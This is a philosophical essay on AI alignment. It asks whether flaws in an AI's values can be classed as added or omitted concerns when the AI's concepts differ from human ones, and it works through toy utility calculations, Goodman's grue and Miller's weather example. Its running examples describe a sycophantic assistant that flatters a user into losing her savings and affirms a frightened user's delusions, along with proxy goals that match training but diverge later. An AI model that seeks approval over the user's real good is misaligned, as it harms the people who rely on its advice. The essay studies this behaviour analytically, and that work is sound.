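# Added and omitted values in AI systems: whether the distinction holds when an AI's concepts differ from human ones

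## Added and omitted concerns, and what ontology mismatch means

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems whose goals agree with what people want. When the goals fail to agree, people tend to say either that the system cares about something humans do not, or that it lacks a concern humans have. It is not clear whether these descriptions identify different errors, though they seem to call for opposite remedies, removing a concern or adding one. The doubt grows when an AI's concepts do not line up with human ones, because calling a concern "extra" or "missing" requires a list to compare against, and the AI and humans may not share one.

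### Outcomes, utility functions and concerns

An outcome is a complete way things could turn out. Suppose a user shows an AI assistant a seriously flawed plan to put her savings into a restaurant. In one outcome, the assistant points out the flaw, and she is annoyed for an evening but keeps her money. In another, the assistant praises the plan, and she is delighted but loses her savings within a year. An agent, meaning any person or thing that acts towards a goal, can rank such outcomes. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The user's friends might give the first outcome a 10 and the second a 1. An assistant that went only by her pleasure on reading the reply would score the second higher.

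The numbers describe how an agent ranks things and need not exist inside the agent. Some agents fit this description badly. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes an agent that refuses to lie now even though refusing will lead it to tell five lies later. An agent with a fixed preference for fewer lies would lie now. A utility function can still describe Carlsmith's agent, but only if the function changes from one moment to the next. The debate over flawed AI values developed around agents with a single stable ranking, and its vocabulary suits them best.

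A feature of outcomes is one of an agent's concerns if the agent prefers one of two outcomes that differ only in that feature. For example, if the user's friends would rather she knew about the flaw in her plan, even if she would keep her money either way, then her knowing the truth is one of their concerns. An added concern is one that the AI has and humans lack, and an omitted concern is the reverse.

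To apply the phrase "other things equal" in that test, somebody has to say which other things must stay the same. For that they need a basis, which is a list of the basic features they use to describe outcomes, and so values. In the restaurant case, one basis lists how pleased the user is and how well she fares in the long run. Another basis could describe the same outcomes by listing how pleased she is and how far her pleasure exceeds her real prospects.

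### The mind without boredom

The standard example of omission comes from *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the human desire not to do the same thing over and over. It would settle on one highly optimised experience and replay it forever.

In a companion case, the agent has every aspect of human value except that it places no value on subjective experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky does not quite know whether such an agent is possible, because consciousness still confuses him to some extent. He also describes the converse, a mind that seeks the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend but has no notion that the feeling should correspond to anything outside it.

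He built these minds to argue that losing a single value can make the future worthless, which is a claim about what powerful optimisation does with a flawed goal. His method matters just as much for the classification. He takes a list of human values, removes one item and leaves the rest unchanged. This assumes that boredom is a separate item on the list, which not everyone accepts, and that the other items keep their meaning without it.

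Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the case in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose that humanity has given a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, all human values except a preference for novelty. It would steer towards a future in which the same "best" day repeats for ever. They add that they do not think this outcome plausible, because engineers who could make a machine care about everything good except novelty would almost surely be able to stop it from acting before they had finished giving it human values.

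In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says current technology is too poor for a close miss of that kind. He expects goals whose terms are roughly right on the training data, but whose highest-scoring outcomes elsewhere are far from what anyone hoped for. So he treats his own example, the clearest case of omission in the literature, as an illustration and not as a prediction. The result he expects looks more like a displaced concern, an AI concern that only partly overlaps a human one.

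Even in the thought experiment, boredom is hard to isolate and remove. In *In Praise of Boredom*, another January 2009 essay, Yudkowsky considered which repetitions bore people. Nobody wants to get bored with breathing, though the motions repeat for decades. Playing one level of Super Mario Brothers forever is supposed to be boring, even if the pixels changed colour slightly each round. A preference for novelty therefore depends on a concept of what counts as the same thing again. Yudkowsky imagines aliens with a narrower concept, who stay interested when only the shade of a pixel changes, so that to a human observer most of their civilisation does the same thing endlessly.

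Even in this example, which involves no AI, whether boredom counts as "omitted" depends on whose concept of sameness the observer uses. These aliens lack an aversion that humans have if the observer uses the human concept, but they avoid repetition as consistently as anyone by their own.

### The assistant that flatters

Addition has a more familiar standard example, sycophancy, which is the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users and affirm what they already believe. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to the behaviour of squirrels. A squirrel hoards nuts because it has an urge to, without any plan to survive the winter and pass on its genes. Natural selection kept the urge because hoarding had that effect. On Yudkowsky and Soares's account, training often reinforced chatbots for flattering the user, and the chatbots seem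 to have ended up with something like a basic drive to flatter, which becomes harmful when a user is at risk of psychosis.

Flattery here is a proxy goal, meaning a goal that agreed with the intended one in training but can conflict with it elsewhere. The human taste for sugar is another example. Sweet food was nourishing for distant ancestors, so liking sweetness led them to much of the same food that a concern for nutrition would have, but the tastiest foods today are actively unhealthy. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an assistant's training data are equally consistent with "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful".

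Their account of where the drive came from needs a qualification. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three small open models through training and scored each checkpoint on three tests of sycophancy. In all nine comparisons, the models had reached at least 92 per cent of their later score before preference training began. Earlier researchers had most often blamed this stage, which adjusts a model towards the answers people rate more highly. It raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

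For models of this size, then, it is hard to argue that approval ratings gave a drive to please to a model that was simply helpful before. "Added" can still be the right label, because it compares the AI with humans, regardless of which stage of training produced the concern. People flatter too, but they are said to lack the wish to please every user as an end in itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred a different assistant to the flattering one. An engineer who could write goals directly might build an assistant that aims to actually help the user and make her life better. It would still praise her when it expected praise to help, but not excessively. The flattering assistant has a drive to flatter that this one doesn't, and it lacks a working concern for the user's real good, which would have led it to tell her about the flaw in her restaurant plan. If the drive to flatter took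 the place of that concern, a single substitution added one value and omitted another, and it is not obvious that this should count as two errors.

Writers on sycophancy lean towards describing it as either an added concern or an omitted one, without treating the choice as important. *Institutional AI* (2026) leans towards addition, presenting sycophancy as approval-seeking that optimisation gradually turns into a latent objective of the model. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for human well-being, emphasises users' long-term interests, which conflict with the pursuit of short-term approval. That is close to saying that the model leaves those interests out.

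*Position* also describes a case that is hard to classify as either an added or an omitted value. When the training labels reward affirmation, models learn to conflate emotional support with endorsement of the user's beliefs. The paper cites reports of delusional spirals in which users expressed fear or uncertainty about what they were going through, while the assistant kept affirming the interpretation behind the fear. A friend would comfort the person and question the belief, because a friend has separate concepts of support and endorsement. If the diagnosis is right, the model has a single concept that combines them. It is awkward to say that such a model has an extra concern for support-and-endorsement, and equally awkward to say that it lacks a concern for support without endorsement, since it does not draw that distinction.

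Giving shared concerns the wrong weights is different from adding or omitting concerns. An AI could care about the user's pleasure and her long-run good, as her friends do, but give too much weight to her pleasure. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same distinction when they warn that partly loading human values into a machine differs from loading all of them with a low weight.

### When the two lists use different concepts

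An ontology is the set of concepts an agent uses to describe the world, and a basis draws its entries from it. Goals also depend on ontologies. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) shows this with an agent that models the world using classical physics. Its goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. When the agent switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer fundamental and may not appear in its model at all, so the goal is no longer well defined until somebody translates it into the new ontology.

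De Blanc tested a translation method on a toy case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see when it has reached either end, but the positions in between look alike. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc ran a program to find mappings between the old and new models that let each reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. In the best result, the ends of one corridor matched the ends of the other, so the goal carried over. The middle position of the five had no counterpart, and the program divided it almost evenly between the two inner positions of the old corridor.

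In a small variation that is not de Blanc's, the original goal is to stand in the second position from the left. The same mapping turns this into a goal that assigns a utility of 1 to the new second position and about one half to the new middle position. The agent now has a reason to prefer the middle to the ends or the fourth position, although nobody added or deleted a concern for the middle. This preference appears because the old and new positions do not correspond one to one.

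Ontology mismatch occurs when one agent's concepts have no one-to-one translation into another's. De Blanc's two corridors belong to a single agent before and after a discovery, but the same mismatch can exist between a human and an AI at the same time, and its degree can vary widely. An AI that maximised paperclips, as people understand paperclips, would have an inhuman goal in human concepts. Carlsmith counts its motivation as human-like in that sense, and "added concern" describes it well. He contrasts honesty with "schmonesty", a concept that leads to honest behaviour throughout training but diverges from honesty in certain other cases. An AI motivated by schmonesty has neither kept the human concern for honesty nor simply dropped it.

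*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* takes the extreme case and supposes, for the sake of argument, that human concepts have no faithful translation into the AI's concepts, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit in the system. An observer could then call every human concern missing and every AI concern extra, so the labels would not help sort the concerns.

Where current systems fall along this range is an open question. Carlsmith expects them to learn concepts such as helpfulness and honesty early in training because they train on so much human writing, which makes it more likely that those concepts also shape their motives. He grants that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it, and he finds it plausible that current models' motives would look quite strange to anyone who really understood them.

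Saying that the flattering assistant has one concern too many means comparing a list of its concerns with a list of human ones, which works only if both lists use the same concepts. This raises three questions. Is the classification well defined, so that a given flaw in an AI's values is an addition or an omission no matter who describes it? If it holds only relative to something, is that the human's concepts, the AI's concepts, or some set of concepts that fits the structure of the world? And does the label help predict anything? If it does, a developer who learns that the assistant has an extra drive rather than a missing concern should expect a difference in either the harm it would do with more power or the repair that would work.

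## How a change of basis changes the verdict

If everyone agrees on a list of features, it is easy to classify a flaw in an AI's values as an omission or an addition. The AI omits a concern if its ranking of outcomes never depends on a feature that humans care about. It has an added concern if it prefers one of two outcomes that match on every feature humans care about.

### Properties that motivate

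Dietrich and List (2012) make this procedure precise in *Where do preferences come from?* Standard decision theory takes a person's preferences as given, and they wanted to explain how those preferences form and change. Their model has a set of alternatives and a set of properties, each of which an alternative either has or lacks. At any moment, only some of these properties motivate the agent. The agent also has a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties. To compare two alternatives, the agent considers only the motivating properties that each one has, and prefers the alternative whose combination ranks higher.

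The example is a choice between four cakes, each of which is sweet or not and healthy or not. The weighing relation ranks "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy" alone, then "sweet" alone, then neither. An agent motivated by both properties ranks the cakes in that order. If only sweetness motivates the agent, the two sweet cakes tie and rank above the other two.

Dietrich and List meant their framework to describe one person at different times, but it can also describe a human and an AI. Suppose the two share a weighing relation, but sweetness and health both motivate the human while only sweetness motivates the AI. The AI then omits health. If the roles are reversed, the AI adds health. If the same properties motivate both agents but the agents weigh combinations of those properties differently, the AI has the right concerns with the wrong weights.

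Dietrich and List prove that, under a mild assumption about which sets of properties can motivate the agent, preferences fit this framework exactly when two conditions hold. The agent must be indifferent between alternatives that share all their motivating properties, and adding or removing a motivating property must not change its preference between two alternatives that both lack that property. An AI that was exactly like a person except for an added interest in paperclips would therefore agree with that person about any two outcomes without paperclips.

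Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom requires a stronger condition. If the mind lacks only the taste for novelty, it should agree with humans about any two equally novel outcomes, even when both are highly novel. That follows only if a motivating property never affects the choice between alternatives that both have it. Dietrich and List do not assume this in general, because the effect of one property may depend on which others are motivating the agent. So even if people agree on the list of properties, removing one may change how the others affect the agent's choices.

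The framework also takes as given which properties motivate the agent. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, raises this objection using the example of a person who prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste. If the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, a model in which only the colour of the cup motivates the person predicts the same choice. One way to tell this model from one based on taste is to offer coffee in a blue cup.

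A fixed list therefore gives a definite verdict only if the ranking covers outcomes that have some of the features without the others. An assistant's training may include few such outcomes. But if the list is agreed and every combination of features on it is ranked, the verdict is settled.

### One assistant, four verdicts

When two people use different lists, their verdicts can differ widely, as a toy calculation shows. The calculation needs only school algebra and does not come from the literature.

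In the restaurant example, let *a* be the user's pleasure on reading the assistant's reply to her flawed plan, and let *b* be how well she fares in the long run, with units chosen so that her friends value one unit of each equally. The friends' utility is a + b. The assistant values only her pleasure, so its utility is a. Suppose the honest reply leads to a = 2 and b = 8, and flattery leads to a = 9 and b = −8. The friends' utility is then 10 for honesty and 1 for flattery. The assistant's is 2 for honesty and 9 for flattery, so it flatters her.

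On the list (a, b), the assistant omits a concern. If b rises while a stays the same, the friends are happier but the assistant is indifferent. It adds no concern, because the friends also care about her pleasure.

We can also describe the same outcomes with two other features, *s* = a + b, which is how things go for her overall, and *d* = a − b, which is how far her pleasure exceeds her prospects. This loses no information, since a = (s + d)/2 and b = (s − d)/2. The friends' utility is now s, and the assistant's is (s + d)/2. On this list, the assistant shares the friends' only concern, s, and adds another, d, so it has omitted nothing. The honest reply has s = 10 and d = −6, while flattery has s = 1 and d = 17, so the assistant's scores are still 2 and 9.

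The verdict changes with the list of features. If the features are a and s, the friends care only about s and the assistant cares only about a, so the assistant omits one concern and adds another. If the features are b and d, the friends' utility is 2b + d and the assistant's is b + d. Both features now matter to both parties, and the assistant's only fault is giving b too little weight.

| Features on the list | Friends' utility | Assistant's utility | Verdict on the assistant |
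|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | a + b | a | omits b |
| s and d | s | (s + d)/2 | adds d |
| a and s | s | a | omits s and adds a |
| b and d | 2b + d | b + d | right concerns, too little weight on b |

The assistant behaves identically in all four rows. It always picks the possible outcome that pleases the user most, so even observing every choice it could make would provide no evidence for one row over another.

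The verdicts differ because "other things equal" means something different on each list. The user's pleasure, a, appears on two of them. On the list (a, b), the friends care about it, because more pleasure with the same prospects leaves her better off overall. On the list (a, s), they don't, because her pleasure can rise while s stays the same only if her prospects fall by as much, and the friends are indifferent to that trade. So whether a feature counts as somebody's concern depends partly on which other features are on the list.

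The number of goals an AI has also depends on the list. The assistant has one simple goal on the list (a, b) and balances two on (s, d). In *What Matters and How it Matters*, Dietrich and List (2017) show something similar for moral theories, which they represent by which properties matter in the theory and how those properties weigh against each other. Any theory with several values can be rewritten as a theory with a single kind of value if the theorist can define new properties by combining old ones. In the extreme case, the only property of an option that matters is being that very option in that very situation, and the theory just ranks these properties.

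Dietrich and List consider such representations unilluminating. They propose deciding in advance which properties are admissible, perhaps because they are natural, simple or salient to humans. People could disagree about whether this rules out s. One person might exclude it on the grounds that the friends really care about two things and s merely adds them up. Another, who thinks of well-being as a single good, might take s as basic, since "how things are going for her overall" is an ordinary thing to care about, and regard b as whatever remains after subtracting her pleasure. The dispute over whether the assistant has omitted or added something would then be about human values, and it would arise even if the AI's concepts were exactly like ours.

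### Grue emeralds and Minnesotan weather

Philosophers discussed this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman introduced the predicate "grue". Given some future time T, a thing is grue if it is examined before T and is green, or if it is not examined before T and is blue. Nothing has to change colour to be grue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. The evidence seems to fit "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green", yet the first generalisation implies that emeralds not examined before T are blue, and the second implies that they are green.

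Goodman uses a second predicate, "bleen", to answer the objection that "grue" is contrived because its definition mentions a time. A thing is bleen if it is blue and someone examines it before T, or if it is green and nobody examines it before T. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as applying to things that are grue if examined before T and bleen otherwise, so for them "green" would be the contrived predicate that mentions a time. *Sceptical Doubts and Puzzles* (Broadview Press, 2011), a supplement for philosophy students, concludes that what a person counts as illegitimate seems to depend on where that person starts. If so, the way people talk partly determines which generalisations their experience supports.

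Neither of the lists (a, b) and (s, d) is algebraically simpler than the other, because each can be defined from the other. The friends can define s as a + b and d as a − b. Somebody who began with s and d could define a as (s + d)/2 and b as (s − d)/2.

Most replies to Goodman try to find a fault in "grue" that "green" does not share. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks 2006) sorts the proposed faults into three groups: "grue" refers to a time or place, it needs a definition in other terms, or it picks out an unnatural property. Because of the symmetry between the two predicates, the first two complaints apply to "green" if one starts from "grue". The third does not depend on the form of the definition, so it can still count against "grue" alone. Goodman himself appealed to entrenchment, the record of a predicate's past use in making predictions, which favours "green". *Entrenchment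 and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (Dorst 2014) remarks that this solution has had surprisingly little attention.

Goodman's "green" and "grue" lead to different predictions, so looking at an emerald after T would show which one applies. The four descriptions of the assistant can't be distinguished this way, because they all give the same ranking of outcomes.

David Miller's weather example, from 1974, is a closer match. Miller was attacking an account of what makes one false theory closer to the truth than another. A simple version of that account compares theories by counting their mistakes about basic features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on truthlikeness presents the example using three features of the weather, which can be hot or not, rainy or not, and windy or not. Suppose it is hot, rainy and windy. Theory A gets only the heat wrong, theory B gets the heat and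 the rain wrong, and theory C gets everything wrong.

Miller then defines two new conditions. The weather is Minnesotan if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and Arizonan if it is both hot and windy or neither. The features "hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan" can describe every state of the weather that "hot, rainy, windy" can, but they reverse the order of the theories.

| | In terms of hot, rainy, windy | Errors | In terms of hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | Errors |
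|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | hot, rainy, windy | 0 | hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| Theory A | not hot, rainy, windy | 1 | not hot, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Theory B | not hot, not rainy, windy | 2 | not hot, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Theory C | not hot, not rainy, not windy | 3 | not hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The definitions are symmetrical here too, even though the new conditions sound artificial. Somebody who started with "Minnesotan" would define rainy weather as weather that is hot exactly when it is Minnesotan, so there is no purely logical reason to prefer the familiar list. Counting an AI's added and omitted concerns is like counting a theory's errors, because both involve comparing two things feature by feature, and the count depends on which features are used.

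Miller's trick also works on the cakes. Call a cake "matched" if it is both sweet and healthy, or neither, and describe each cake by whether it is healthy and whether it is matched. A sweet cake is then either healthy and matched or unhealthy and unmatched. The AI that cares only about sweetness therefore responds to both features, as the human does. In these terms, it no longer omits health, because sweetness is now described partly by health.

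On this list, being matched makes a healthy cake better and an unhealthy one worse, for both the human and the AI. One could therefore reject the list by requiring each feature to always count in the same direction. That requirement doesn't settle the assistant's case, because every utility in the table of four verdicts is a weighted sum and so already meets it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry considers two replies to Miller that remain open. One is that some predicates are better than others because they "carve reality at the joints". If "hot", "rainy" and "windy" correspond to real divisions in the world and "Minnesotan" does not, we should count errors about the first three. For the assistant, the corresponding claim would be that one of the four lists, perhaps pleasure and long-run prospects, captures the real structure of what is at stake, and that the verdict on that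 list is the true one. If this reply worked, it would preserve the distinction between added and omitted concerns, but it needs an account of what makes a list of concepts the right one.

The other reply, which Pavel Tichý made in 1978, is that the two weather languages describe different possibilities. In the familiar language, theory A is close to the truth because it differs from it in only one respect, but in the other language it differs in every respect. If a possibility is partly defined by which other possibilities are close to it, the supposed translation between the languages is a mistake. But then people who use different basic concepts could no longer disagree about the same weather. Applied to values, Tichý's reply would mean that (a, b) and (s, d) describe different outcomes. That is hard to believe of the restaurant case, because flattery ends with the same woman losing the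 same savings whichever list the friends use.

### Checking every direction

We can ask how much of the classification survives a change of list without settling which list is right. One way is to allow some changes and keep only the verdicts that stay the same under all of them.

In a linear change of basis, each new feature is a weighted sum of the old ones, as s and d are. Choosing a list of two features means choosing two directions in which an outcome can change. For the list (a, b), one direction raises only the user's pleasure and the other raises only her prospects. For (s, d), raising s while holding d fixed raises her pleasure and her prospects by equal amounts, and raising d while holding s fixed raises her pleasure and lowers her prospects by the same amount. The procedure for a fixed list checks only that list's two directions, so a verdict that does not depend on the list has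 to take account of every direction.

A direction is neutral for an agent if moving in that direction from any starting point leaves the agent's utility unchanged. The friends have one neutral direction, which is to trade a point of the user's prospects for a point of her pleasure. The assistant has a different one, which is to change her prospects and leave her pleasure the same. By this standard, the assistant has an added concern, because it likes the trade that the friends are indifferent to. It also has an omitted concern, because the friends care about the change that it is indifferent to.

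This explains all four verdicts. Direction a is neutral for the assistant, and direction s is neutral for the friends. The list (a, b) contains a but not s, so anyone who uses it notices the omission but misses the addition. The list (s, d) contains s but not a, so its users notice only the addition. The list (a, s) contains both, so it shows both errors. The list (b, d) contains neither, so it shows only a difference in weights.

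The result holds for any number of features, so long as both utilities are weighted sums. With three features, an agent's neutral directions form a plane, and two different planes through the same point each contain directions that the other lacks. If the human and the AI have different planes, the AI therefore has both an added and an omitted concern. If they have the same plane, the AI either agrees with humans completely or ranks everything in exactly the reverse order. The only other exception is an agent that is indifferent to everything. When two weighted sums disagree in any other way, the verdict that the AI only omitted or only added something is an artefact of the list of features.

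But human preferences are seldom weighted sums. People usually want a mixture of good things, and care less about getting more of what they already have plenty of. Suppose that a and b cannot fall below zero, that the friends' utility is √a + √b, and that the assistant's is √a. The friends' preferences are now different, but the assistant ranks outcomes as before, because √a rises whenever a does.

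The friends no longer have a neutral direction, because no fixed rate of exchange between pleasure and prospects leaves them indifferent everywhere. If the user has 1 point of pleasure and 9 of prospects, giving up a point of prospects for a point of pleasure raises the friends' utility by about 0.24. If she has 9 of pleasure and 1 of prospects, the same trade lowers it by about 0.84. The assistant still has its neutral direction, since changes in b alone never matter to it. By this standard the assistant has an omitted concern and no added one, and no linear change of list can alter that. Someone who checked only s and d would miss the omission, because both agents respond to both features, but would find it by checking the other directions.

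That makes omission look more robust than the first calculation suggested, and for a more realistic kind of preference, but the result depends on how one measures pleasure and prospects. Suppose someone instead uses the scales A = √a and B = √b. The friends' utility is then A + B and the assistant's is A. These are the weighted sums from the original example, so the assistant makes both errors again. To defend the verdict of pure omission, one would have to explain why a is the proper scale for pleasure and √a is not. Savings come in dollars, which might justify a particular scale for them, but it is much harder to see what would justify one for pleasure.

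### When only ties and their order remain

Suppose any redescription is allowed as long as different outcomes keep different descriptions. Directions and amounts then no longer mean anything, because redescription can bend and stretch them. Redescription preserves only which outcomes an agent ranks as equally good and the order in which it ranks the rest. A set of outcomes that an agent ranks as equally good is an indifference class.

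These classes are enough to define both errors. The AI has an omitted concern if it is indifferent between two outcomes that humans rank differently. It has an added concern if it prefers one outcome to another when humans are indifferent between them. This fits Dietrich and List's account, on which an agent with three motivating properties can have at most eight indifference classes, one for each combination of properties. Some classes may merge when a property stops motivating the agent, and some may split when a new property starts to.

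For a pure omission, the AI must be indifferent wherever humans are, and in some other cases too. Its utility is then a many-to-one function of human utility, so anyone who knows how good an outcome is for humans can work out how the AI scores it, but not the other way round. For example, suppose an assistant agrees with the friends about every outcome they score below 10, and treats all outcomes from 10 upwards as equally good. It is indifferent between outcomes that the friends score 10 and 14, but it never prefers one of two outcomes that they rank equally, so no redescription can turn this omission into an addition.

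Pure addition is the reverse case, in which human utility is a many-to-one function of the AI's utility. For example, an AI might rank outcomes as humans do and use the number of paperclips only to break ties. If human utility, u, is always a whole number and there are c paperclips, the AI's utility could be u + c/(1 + c). The fraction is always less than 1, so no number of paperclips can outweigh one point of human utility. Rounding the AI's utility down gives u.

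The assistant with the square roots is not a pure omission here, because it has an added concern as well as an omitted one. Compare an outcome in which a is 4 and b is 0 with one in which both are 1. The friends score both outcomes 2, but the assistant scores them 2 and 1. It prefers one of two outcomes that the friends consider equally good, which counts as an added concern. The omitted concern shows up if b rises from 0 to 9 while a stays at 4. The friends' score then rises from 2 to 5, while the assistant's stays at 2.

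Most disagreements between smoothly varying utilities involve both added and omitted values. If an AI's utility is a function of human utility, then wherever the AI cares about the features at all, it trades them against each other at the same rates as humans. If the rates differ even slightly at some outcome, the AI cares about some small trade to which humans are indifferent, which is an added value, and humans care about another to which the AI is indifferent, which is an omitted value.

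| Human utility | AI's utility | On the list (a, b) | Under linear changes | Under any redescription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | a | omission | both | both |
| √a + √b | √a | omission | omission | both |
| a + b | a + b, capped at 10 | neither | neither | omission |

The capped assistant is the only pure omission in the last column, and it is unlike the standard examples. It responds to everything the friends care about and weighs it all as they do, so neither of the other methods detects anything missing. It lacks an interest in telling good outcomes from better ones, which people wouldn't normally list as a human value alongside novelty or honesty.

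Indifference classes are also a poor guide when people are rarely indifferent. The human in the cake example ranks all four cakes differently, so an AI has no ties to break and can't count as having an added concern. An AI that ignored sweetness and preferred unhealthy cakes to healthy ones would count as only omitting a concern, even though it would reverse the human's preference for any healthy cake over any unhealthy one. The method misses this reversal because it ignores the order of the classes, which accounts for most of the disagreement in a case like this.

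The verdict also changes for Yudkowsky's mind without boredom. People want novelty, but they will give some of it up for enough comfort or company. So there are presumably two lives, one more varied and the other more comfortable, between which a given person would be indifferent. The mind without boredom prefers the more comfortable one. By the only standard that holds under every redescription, it has an added concern as well as an omitted one, even though Yudkowsky removed only boredom.

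## Concepts that do not match one to one

The lists of features compared so far all carry the same information, so anyone can translate one into another without loss. An AI's concepts may not match human ones this closely. The AI might be unable to tell apart two outcomes that people rank very differently, or it might distinguish outcomes that people describe in the same words.

A concept sorts outcomes into those it applies to and those it doesn't. Two ontologies may sort outcomes identically and differ only in their names for the concepts. One AI concept may cover several human ones, or one human concept may cover several AI ones. Two concepts may overlap only partly, so that each applies to some outcomes the other leaves out. And a concept in one ontology may have no counterpart in the other. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, discusses such mismatches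 using ideas from the philosophy of science. These range from reduction, where the terms of one theory can be defined in another, to incommensurability, where the theories have no common terms.

### Renaming, merging and splitting

The easy case is an AI concept that differs from a human one only in name. An AI might represent nutrition by a string of numbers that no person would recognise. If it applies that concept to exactly the foods that people call nutritious, a dictionary is enough to translate between the two vocabularies, and a concern for nutrition is the same concern in both. Whatever counts as "added" or "omitted" in one vocabulary also does in the other. These verdicts still depend on the list of features, but no more than they would for two human observers, and there is no need to speak of a displaced concern.

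The assistant that cannot separate emotional support from endorsement is a case of merging. Suppose a frightened user believes that her neighbours are spying on her. The assistant can comfort her, endorse the belief, do both or do neither. A friend would rank comfort alone first and endorsement alone last. The assistant has a single concept, which we can call affirmation, that covers any reply that comforts or endorses. If affirmation is all the assistant cares about, it ranks three of the four replies equally, including the friend's first and last choices.

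That is an omission on any list that separates comfort from endorsement. It differs from the omission in Yudkowsky's mind without boredom, which could presumably tell a varied life from a repetitive one but wouldn't care. The assistant can't care about comfort in particular because it has no separate concept of it. Nor does it share the friend's concern for comfort, since endorsement would satisfy it just as well. The assistant omits the distinction between the two, but the concern it does have is better described as displaced.

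Splitting happens whenever someone learns to make finer distinctions. In a model based on the ideal gas laws, a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen at the same temperature and pressure are the same situation. The more accurate van der Waals equations distinguish them because the molecules of different gases take up different amounts of space. In 2020 the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong introduced the term "model splintering" for what can happen to a goal when concepts split in this way. One of his examples is honour, which people at various times treated as a single, clear concept. It has since split into personal integrity, reputation, the privileges of rank, chastity and more. If an AI's instructions, written in the old vocabulary, told it to promote honour, it would be unclear which of these it should promote.

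In Armstrong's formal version, a model has a set of features, a set of environments in which it works, and probabilities that connect the features. A refinement is a better model that covers all the old environments, possibly dividing one of them into several. Let *q* map each new environment to the old one it came from. A reward function R on the old model can carry over as any function R* for which R*(e) = R(q(e)) in every environment e that the old model covered. Many functions may satisfy this condition, and it does not constrain R* in environments that the old model left out.

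Armstrong illustrates the problem with an example borrowed from Yudkowsky, a machine that sorts objects. In training, every object is either a smooth red cube that stays dark at night or a furry blue egg that glows. The machine's supervisor pays attention only to colour and wants it to count red objects. Counting smooth objects or counting cubes would earn the same reward. So would a stranger rule that gives an object 1 point for being a cube and half a point each for being smooth and staying dark, then subtracts 1 point for being red. Under this rule, every red cube still scores 1 and every blue egg scores 0.

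The rules give different scores once a furry red cube that stays dark appears. The cube scores 1 if the machine counts red objects or cubes, 0 if it counts smooth objects, and one half under the stranger rule. Armstrong says the reward has splintered when the natural ways of extending it give different results like this.

Judged by the list of four features, a machine with the stranger rule has three added concerns, and it treats redness, the only feature its supervisor cared about, as a defect. Yet it sorted perfectly throughout training. Armstrong points out that it would do well even when it could see only an object's colour. It would infer that a red object was a smooth cube and score it accordingly, as long as the old correlations held.

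An AI that splits a human concept in two might also prefer one half to the other. The usual test counts this preference as an added concern because people rank the two halves equally, but they may do so only because they have never drawn the distinction. Armstrong separates preferences that people have but haven't expressed in enough detail from preferences that are fundamentally underdefined. If people have a preference they haven't expressed, further questions could show that they share the AI's concern, in which case it isn't an addition. If their preferences are underdefined, there is no human ranking to compare with the AI's, and calling the AI's preference an addition would mistake the lack of a human view for indifference.

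### When approval and help come apart

When one ontology merges or splits the other's concepts, one of the two is strictly finer. When their concepts only partly overlap, neither is finer, and the best translation can depend on which outcomes the translator considers.

Suppose the flattering assistant judges its replies only by whether the user approves, while the user's friends care about whether the replies helped her. The illustrative percentages below show how often each of the four kinds of outcome might occur in training, and once the assistant has become good at seeking approval.

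| Kind of outcome | In training | Once the assistant seeks approval |
|---|---|---|
| Helped, and she approves | 49% | 15% |
| Helped, but she does not approve | 1% | 5% |
| Not helped, but she approves | 1% | 75% |
| Not helped, and she does not approve | 49% | 5% |
| "Approves" matches "helped" | 98% | 20% |

In training, "helped" is an excellent translation of "approves", because the two match in 98 per cent of outcomes, and 49 of every 50 replies that the user approves of have helped her. The assistant then finds replies that please her without doing her any good, and the match falls to 20 per cent. Of the replies she approves of, only 15 in every 90 (about 17 per cent) now help her. Those she doesn't approve of are more likely to help, at 5 in every 10.

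Someone who translated only the later outcomes might therefore match "helped" with "does not approve", which would be right 80 per cent of the time, but assuming that no reply ever helps her would be right just as often. Another translator might count each of the four kinds once, reasoning that a definition should hold in every possible case. "Approves" and "helped" then match in 50 per cent of cases, as one would expect of two unrelated concepts.

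These ways of counting lead to different verdicts on the same assistant. If "approves" means "helped", as the training data suggest, the assistant has the same concern as her friends and nothing is wrong with it. If the two are unrelated, it has added a concern for approval and omitted one for help. If we go by the later outcomes, it wants nearly the opposite of what her friends want.

The later outcomes are the ones people will have to live with, which may be a reason to count them. But they occur as often as they do because the assistant seeks approval. To know in advance which frequencies to use, an observer must already know what the assistant seeks, and the observer wanted the translation in order to find that out.

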